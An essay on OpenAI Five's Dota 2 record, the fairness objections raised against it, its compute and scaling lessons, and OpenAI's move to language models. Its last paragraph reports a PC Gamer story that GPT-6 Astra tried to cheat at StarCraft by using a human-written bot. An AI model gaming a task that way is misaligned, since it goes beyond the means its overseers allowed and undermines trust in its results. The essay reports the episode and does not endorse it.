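
OpenAI's figure of 99.4% counts all 3,140 games that the humans abandoned as wins for the bots, including some that people left right after the draft. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Since people mostly quit games they were losing, the lower figure probably slightly understates the bots' strength.

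The 99.4% win rate applies only to the 7,257 competitive games. Some accounts apply it to 42,729 games, but that number includes games in which people played alongside the bots, as GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* makes clear. OpenAI's own totals, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), include 35,466 cooperative games. Adding the competitive games gives 42,723, which leaves six games unexplained.

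The first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat the bots in 45 minutes. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the most successful team won ten games in a row with a consistent plan. Its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along separate lanes. They killed the bots' creeps before the creeps reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and run. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once they had exposed the ancient, they could destroy it before the bots returned to defend it.

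The bots had lost games in 2018 because of much the same weakness. They were extremely good at fighting as a group, so the way to beat them was to avoid fights.

Brockman said after the event that nobody had found the easy exploits common in hand-written game bots. The results mostly support him. Dozens of amateurs had beaten the one-on-one bot in a day, whereas a single team accounted for ten of OpenAI Five's 42 losses in the Arena. But the average team played only a little more than two games, which is not long enough to learn much about an opponent. The bots couldn't learn during the event, because OpenAI had exported a fixed copy of the network. The Arena is therefore good evidence that OpenAI Five could beat almost any team meeting it for the first time. It is weaker evidence of how the bots would have done against good players with weeks to study them, and one team's ten wins in a row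 suggest that N0tail may have been right.

Cooperative games were almost five times as common as competitive ones. OpenAI was surprised that the bots could play with people at all, because it had trained each copy of the network only with other copies as teammates. Testers said they felt supported. The commentator Sheever said of a bot that died trying to help her, "he believed in me. I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates." But OpenAI had not yet studied how the bots' behaviour changed around humans, and it did not show that a mixed team was stronger than an ordinary human one.

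### Was it a fair contest?

Matthew Gault of Motherboard thought the win over OG was "basically cheating". Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating* quotes him crediting it to "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage". The advantage was mainly that OpenAI Five received game data directly. A human has to look around the map and click on things to find out how healthy an enemy is or whether a teammate's spell is ready, but OpenAI Five received all of this at every step, for all five heroes. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI research, had made the same complaint in 2018.

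OpenAI used the feed to avoid the computation needed to draw the screen and because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision. Berner and colleagues doubted that using the feed instead of the screen seriously biased the comparison with humans. That is hard to accept for group fights, where five players have to agree on a target within a second or so and judge whether their combined damage will kill it. It is more plausible for decisions such as which lane to defend. The feed also left out some information. For example, the bots for a long time could not see the area covered by one hero's Shrapnel attack and walked away only after it had begun to hurt them.

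In its record of changes for 18 August 2018, OpenAI listed the removal of "cheating" observations (the quotation marks are OpenAI's) without further explanation. The Benchmark took place before that date, so the bots may have had some information during it that their opponents lacked. The matches in Vancouver and the win over OG came after the removal.

The objection that the bots reacted faster than people was stronger at first than by the end. In June 2018 the bots reacted in 80 milliseconds on average. Engadget's *'Dota 2' veterans steamrolled by AI team in exhibition match* reported that OpenAI raised this to 200 for the Benchmark. The final average was 217. The network observed every fourth frame, and the game carried out its chosen action one observation later, so a response to something new took between 167 and 267 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a simple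 visual signal in a laboratory, and probably longer in a real game of Dota. Irpan thought the bots now looked like players with very good mechanical skills rather than superhuman ones.

During the Arena, OpenAI's Dota team answered questions on Reddit. A member writing as nadipity said the bots' advantage was less their speed than that nothing surprised them. According to nadipity, humans almost always won when they raced a bot for something both expected. But when an enemy suddenly appeared, the bot responded as fast as ever, while a person needed a moment to take it in.

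The scripts probably hurt the bots more than they helped. Hand-written scripts determined which items heroes bought, which abilities they improved, which items they kept ready to use and where the courier went. OpenAI had experimented with letting the network control some of this. The network learned to swap items about as well as the script did, but the team went back to the script before the OG match while trying to fix unstable training. Players also noticed that the bots sometimes placed four wards in the same spot. The team thought the script kept buying wards and the heroes dropped them to make room for better items.

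The scripts brought some human knowledge into a system that otherwise learned from self-play. People had worked out the standard purchases, and when OpenAI varied them in training, it picked the extra items from those that humans usually bought for each hero.

### Seventeen heroes

The small pool of heroes was the most serious restriction. OpenAI had started with heroes it thought would be easy to learn, such as those with ranged attacks and simple abilities. It also banned four sources of extra units or illusions, including the item Manta Style, because it had not built a way for the network to control several units at once. OG played under the same rules, but its players had spent their careers learning a game with a hundred more heroes and could not use most of that knowledge.

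Berner and colleagues argued that adding more heroes would mostly have required more training. In a small experiment, an agent trained with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one trained with 17. They guessed that a full-scale agent would need a similar amount of extra time to reach a high level.

However, the experiment covered only early training and tested every agent in games with the same five heroes. It therefore showed that practising with 80 heroes did little harm to an agent's play with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75.

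After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the main agent with more heroes, up to 25. The agent played the new heroes at roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach a professional level before the OG match. OpenAI had not worked out why progress was slow. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need different opponents, or that the agent might need more time to play them as well as the heroes it had practised for months.

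The agent could quickly become good with new heroes, but nobody showed that it could become excellent with them. A critic in the Reddit discussion calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, against 167,549,733 for all 117. Those counts exaggerate the difficulty, since neither people nor networks learn each team from scratch. But OpenAI's drafting method, which evaluated every possible match-up in advance, would not work with all 117 heroes. The number of match-ups would rise from about 4.9 million to more than 20 quadrillion, so OpenAI would have needed a different drafting system as well as more training.

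The team chose not to continue competing. David Farhi, one of its researchers, said during the Arena that after beating OG with 17 heroes, the team had less to gain from further competition and would use Dota for research instead.

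## What did the project show about scaling, and why did OpenAI turn to language models?

When OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019, it wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." The team beat the world champions with PPO, an algorithm it already had in 2017. But a few months later it trained a second agent with a fifth as much computation, and that agent beat the first almost every time.

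### How much computation it took

By the day of the OG match, ten months of training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, according to Berner and colleagues. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second, so the total is about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. In that time, the agent played about 45,000 years of Dota.

The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the optimizers, the GPUs that updated the parameters, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose actions and the CPUs that ran the games each made up about another 30%, and overhead made up the last 10%. The figure also excludes side experiments and false starts. OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times larger than AlphaGo's, a network 20 times larger and a training run 25 times longer.

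OpenAI attributed the improvement between the August 2018 losses and the OG match to "8x more training compute", which it said it had achieved by training for longer, the only option left. Longer training was only part of the increase. The agent's experience grew 4.5 times, from about 10,000 years to 45,000, but the team also made the network 3.6 times larger on 26 August 2018, three days after the second loss in Vancouver. Each step of play then needed roughly 3.6 times the computation. If the optimizers used the same share of the play throughout, total compute grew 13 or 14 times. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the eightfold figure.

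The team also fixed bugs and added observations, items and actions during those months, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of compute. Berner and colleagues published a curve of TrueSkill against compute that rises until the OG match. But they rated every version of OpenAI Five in the final edition of the game, which put older versions at a disadvantage, so part of the rise probably reflects changes to the game.

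### Larger batches

OpenAI tested scale more cleanly by varying the batch size, the amount of play that goes into each update. In small runs covering about the first week of training, Berner and colleagues compared batches of 123,000 and 983,000 time steps. The larger batch reached a TrueSkill of 175 about 2.5 times faster but needed eight times the machines, so it used roughly three times as much computation in total. This was still a good trade for a team with a deadline, because it could cut a five-month wait to two months.

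Members of the Dota team had already helped to study when such a trade pays off. An update relies on an estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the progress that one update makes with a batch of size $B$:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}$$

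Here $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the progress from an update with no noise. The "gradient noise scale", $\mathcal{B}$, measures how much the estimates from single examples vary compared with their average. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update while the batch is much smaller than $\mathcal{B}$, but mostly wastes computation once it is much larger.

The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten on tasks from image recognition to Atari games. That size ranged from 20 examples for a simple image model to more than 10 million for five-on-five Dota. The Dota figure is a lower bound because the researchers lacked the resources for the full set of runs and instead used the batch size the Dota team had already chosen.

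With a noise scale of 10 million, the formula predicts that the larger batch in the Dota test would be at least five times faster, but it was only 2.5 times faster. The most likely reason is that the noise scale grows during training, as the easy improvements run out, and the test covered only the start of training. Berner and colleagues also kept the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas McCandlish and colleagues tuned it for each one.

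### Rerun

In May 2019 OpenAI began training a second agent, called Rerun, from random parameters. From the first day, Rerun used the final versions of the game, the network and the code. After two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, it was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped the run there, although Rerun was still improving.

The original agent had trained for months with a smaller network, missing observations and buggy code, and OpenAI had converted it to a new format more than twenty times. Its skill eventually levelled off below Rerun's. Nobody has determined how much of the gap came from learning under outdated conditions and how much, if any, came from lasting harm done by the conversions. Their combined effect was large, since Rerun, trained with a settled design, became a much better agent with a fifth of the compute.

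OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because it arrived at Rerun's design by training the first agent. Berner and colleagues estimated that restarting training after each of twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. This estimate makes the crude assumption that each restart would have taken as long as Rerun.

OpenAI wrote that achieving and using the scale was "the bulk of our research effort", and Szymon Sidor had told Y Combinator in 2017 that most of the project's work was engineering. OpenAI's claim about scale is convincing if "scale" includes this work, but adding machines to the August 2018 system would not have been enough.

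### Can anyone predict the gains?

At the 2026 trial, Greg Brockman recalled that the first Dota bot had kept improving as the team doubled its computing power. "There was no limit," he said, according to The Verge, adding that the team had kept expecting the gains to stop. The team had no way to predict those gains. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues gave language modelling a way to do so by showing that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as the model, the data and the compute grow.

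Reinforcement learning has no equally convenient measure of error. In the arcade game StarPilot, for instance, an agent has to learn a good deal of aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring an agent's "intrinsic performance", $I$, which is the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same score. Across several games, including one-on-one Dota, they found that

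$$\frac{1}{I^{k}} = \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{m}{E}\right)^{q}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term is what a small network costs and the second is what too little play costs, so the equation gives the best way to divide a budget between the two. In most of the games, the best network for a given budget was smaller than in language or image modelling, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. For Dota they found that a network needs about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size that learns to recognise handwritten digits.

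Intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, so it cannot predict how good an agent will become. For Dota, Hilton and colleagues could use TrueSkill instead. Each doubling of compute added a roughly constant number of points, much as Brockman remembered, but this pattern did not hold at the highest ratings. They suspected that their family of networks had a maximum skill. They did not trust their exact exponents, partly because they took snapshots of long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each compute budget.

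In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied ratings to single-player games. They gave two agents the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and computed ratings from the results. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in StarPilot and 224 in the survival game Craftax, and small runs successfully predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. But the researchers wrote that reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. In Craftax, the best network size briefly fell as compute grew, and they argued that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. Their largest run used $10^{19}$ operations, while OpenAI Five used several thousand times as many.

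For language models the picture is clearer, though there are ceilings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They found that the share of correct answers, $R$, follows an S-shaped curve in compute, $C$:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

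The model's curve starts at $R_0$, is halfway to its ceiling $A$ when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and climbs more steeply if $b$ is large. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. Methods differed in their ceilings as well as their speed, and some that led with little compute fell behind with more. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rerun fits this pattern because it also passed a level where the original design had stalled.

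### When OpenAI changed course

OpenAI was already working on language models before OpenAI Five beat OG, so the victory cannot have prompted it to start. It released GPT-1, a network trained to predict the next word in a text, in June 2018, the month it announced OpenAI Five. GPT-2, a larger version of much the same model, followed in February 2019, two months before the OG match.

OpenAI still planned to keep using Dota when it won. In April 2019 it called the game a more interesting and difficult test for reinforcement learning than the standard ones, and said it would use Dota to study learning from less data and cooperation with humans. Rerun followed that summer, and Berner and colleagues published their paper on 13 December. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 and began selling access to it. By the end of that year, Brockman described GPT-3 as the company's first general-purpose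 system that was "immediately commercially valuable", in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020).

### Why language models took over

The only reason on record from the time of the OG match is that reinforcement learning needed so much experience. OpenAI conceded in April 2019 that this could be "impractical outside of a game or simulated environment." Hilton and colleagues later roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play one-on-one Dota as well as their best extrapolated network did after 5 billion steps, which makes people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. A game can easily supply the extra experience, but most useful work has no simulator that runs thousands of copies at once. A language model doesn't need one because it learns from text that people have already written.

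OpenAI Five also could not apply its skill outside Dota, because its network could only read data from a match and issue game commands. OpenAI reused its training platform, Rapid, to teach a robot hand to turn a block, and the hand worked in the real world after training entirely in simulation. This partly answers the objection about simulators, but the hand still needed its own simulator and training run. A single language model, by contrast, can attempt any task that someone can put into words.

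In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called the field's years of work on games "a misstep" that OpenAI had shared. He had wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's job, and did not see how games would lead there. He was equally critical of his own project at OpenAI, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started from scratch, so it pressed keys at random and almost never earned a reward. He thinks a network has to learn good internal representations from text before it can usefully learn to act.

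Karpathy's argument explains the web agent's failure better than it explains Dota, where an agent started from nothing and became world-class. In Dota, the agent had a reward that people had designed in detail and an opponent that was always at the right level. Office work has neither, so his argument holds for the tasks that OpenAI ultimately cared about.

The power laws that made scaling predictable were published in 2020, about a year after GPT-2, so they came too late to start OpenAI's shift to language models. They may well have encouraged OpenAI to spend heavily on later models, though. Language models became commercially valuable later still, but commercial value mattered to a company that had failed in 2017 to agree on how to pay for its computers. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 to fund its work, and a language model could bring in revenue in a way that a Dota-playing system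 could not.

Brockman has since offered broader explanations. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that specialising in one field had felt like giving up on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that every business is "a language business". He was discussing company strategy rather than Dota, and language models had already succeeded by then. In 2026 he told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was over, because they would lead to AGI. These remarks are good evidence of why OpenAI has stayed with language, but weak evidence of what its leaders thought in 2019.

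The dates suggest that language began as one project among several and won out because it had cheaper data, wider uses and eventually customers. The Dota project probably contributed by making OpenAI's leaders more willing to bet on scale, since they had watched a familiar algorithm keep improving for two years.

### What carried over

Several people whose work contributed to the Dota project went on to work on language models. Jakub Pachocki, who set the project's research direction with Sidor, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula from their batch-size study on both Dota and a language model, and Kaplan and McCandlish went on to lead the 2020 work on scaling laws.

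OpenAI later used PPO in training its chatbots. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. These scores served as the reward, which in Dota 2 had been based on gold, towers and wins.

Reinforcement learning returned on a large scale in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Khatri and colleagues report that its successor, o3, used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Their starting method still used PPO's clipped ratio, but they got better results from a variant that limits the weight of an unusual word without ignoring it. They also let machines keep generating answers while new parameters arrived, much as OpenAI Five's policy changed mid-game. They credit this design to work from 2025, so engineers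 may have developed it twice independently.

OpenAI Five learned everything by reinforcement, but the balance between the two kinds of learning is very different now. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours, just 3.75% of the compute used to train the underlying language model. Researchers are still studying how best to divide compute between the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines this question in chess, using models that first imitate human games and then improve through reinforcement learning.

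Systems that start from a language model can attempt tasks they have never trained on, which OpenAI Five could not, but training in one field still does not reliably transfer to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

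### Back to the screen and keyboard

In 2015, OpenAI's founders imagined an AI that could do any task on a computer by seeing the pixels on the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI Five instead read the game's data directly. Brockman described the 2015 plan in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and said that computer use had finally "crossed the threshold" for him with GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI released in 2026.

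A model that can operate a computer can in principle play any game on it, but it can also look for another way to win. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reported for PC Gamer that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage in the strategy game by using a bot that a human had written. OpenAI Five could not have done this, because its only possible actions were the moves of a Dota hero. The StarCraft episode does not show how well a general model plays by itself. Dota would be a demanding test of that, because OpenAI Five's pace of more than seven actions a second leaves almost no time for the long written reasoning that today's models rely on.
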